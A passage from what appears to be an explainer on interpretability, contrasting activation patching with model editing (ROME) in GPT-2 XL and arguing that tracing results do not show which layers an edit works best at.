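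In Network B from the earlier comparison, the comma carries none of the effect of $x_1$, but the output contains the term $3h$, so an experimenter can start from the "great" prompt, lower $h$ by 7/3, and obtain exactly the output of the "terrible" prompt. Patching measures the effect a state carries when the prompt changes, whereas editing only requires that some change to the state can produce the desired output.

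Makelov and colleagues suggest a mechanism in real models. In a wide range of GPT-2 XL's middle layers, they approximated ROME with an intervention along one direction, similar to the patch that opens a dormant route. When they removed the part of that direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the intervention almost stopped working. Every score fell below 0.001 on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model gives the new answer a probability of 1). An edit may therefore create a new route to an answer without altering the one the model used before.

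This shows that we cannot infer where an edit will work best from where information passes. It does not refute tracing results about positions or paths, because the edit tests neither. Someone who wants to change a fact has to compare edits at several layers, including those where tracing finds little, and check how each edit affects related and unrelated facts.
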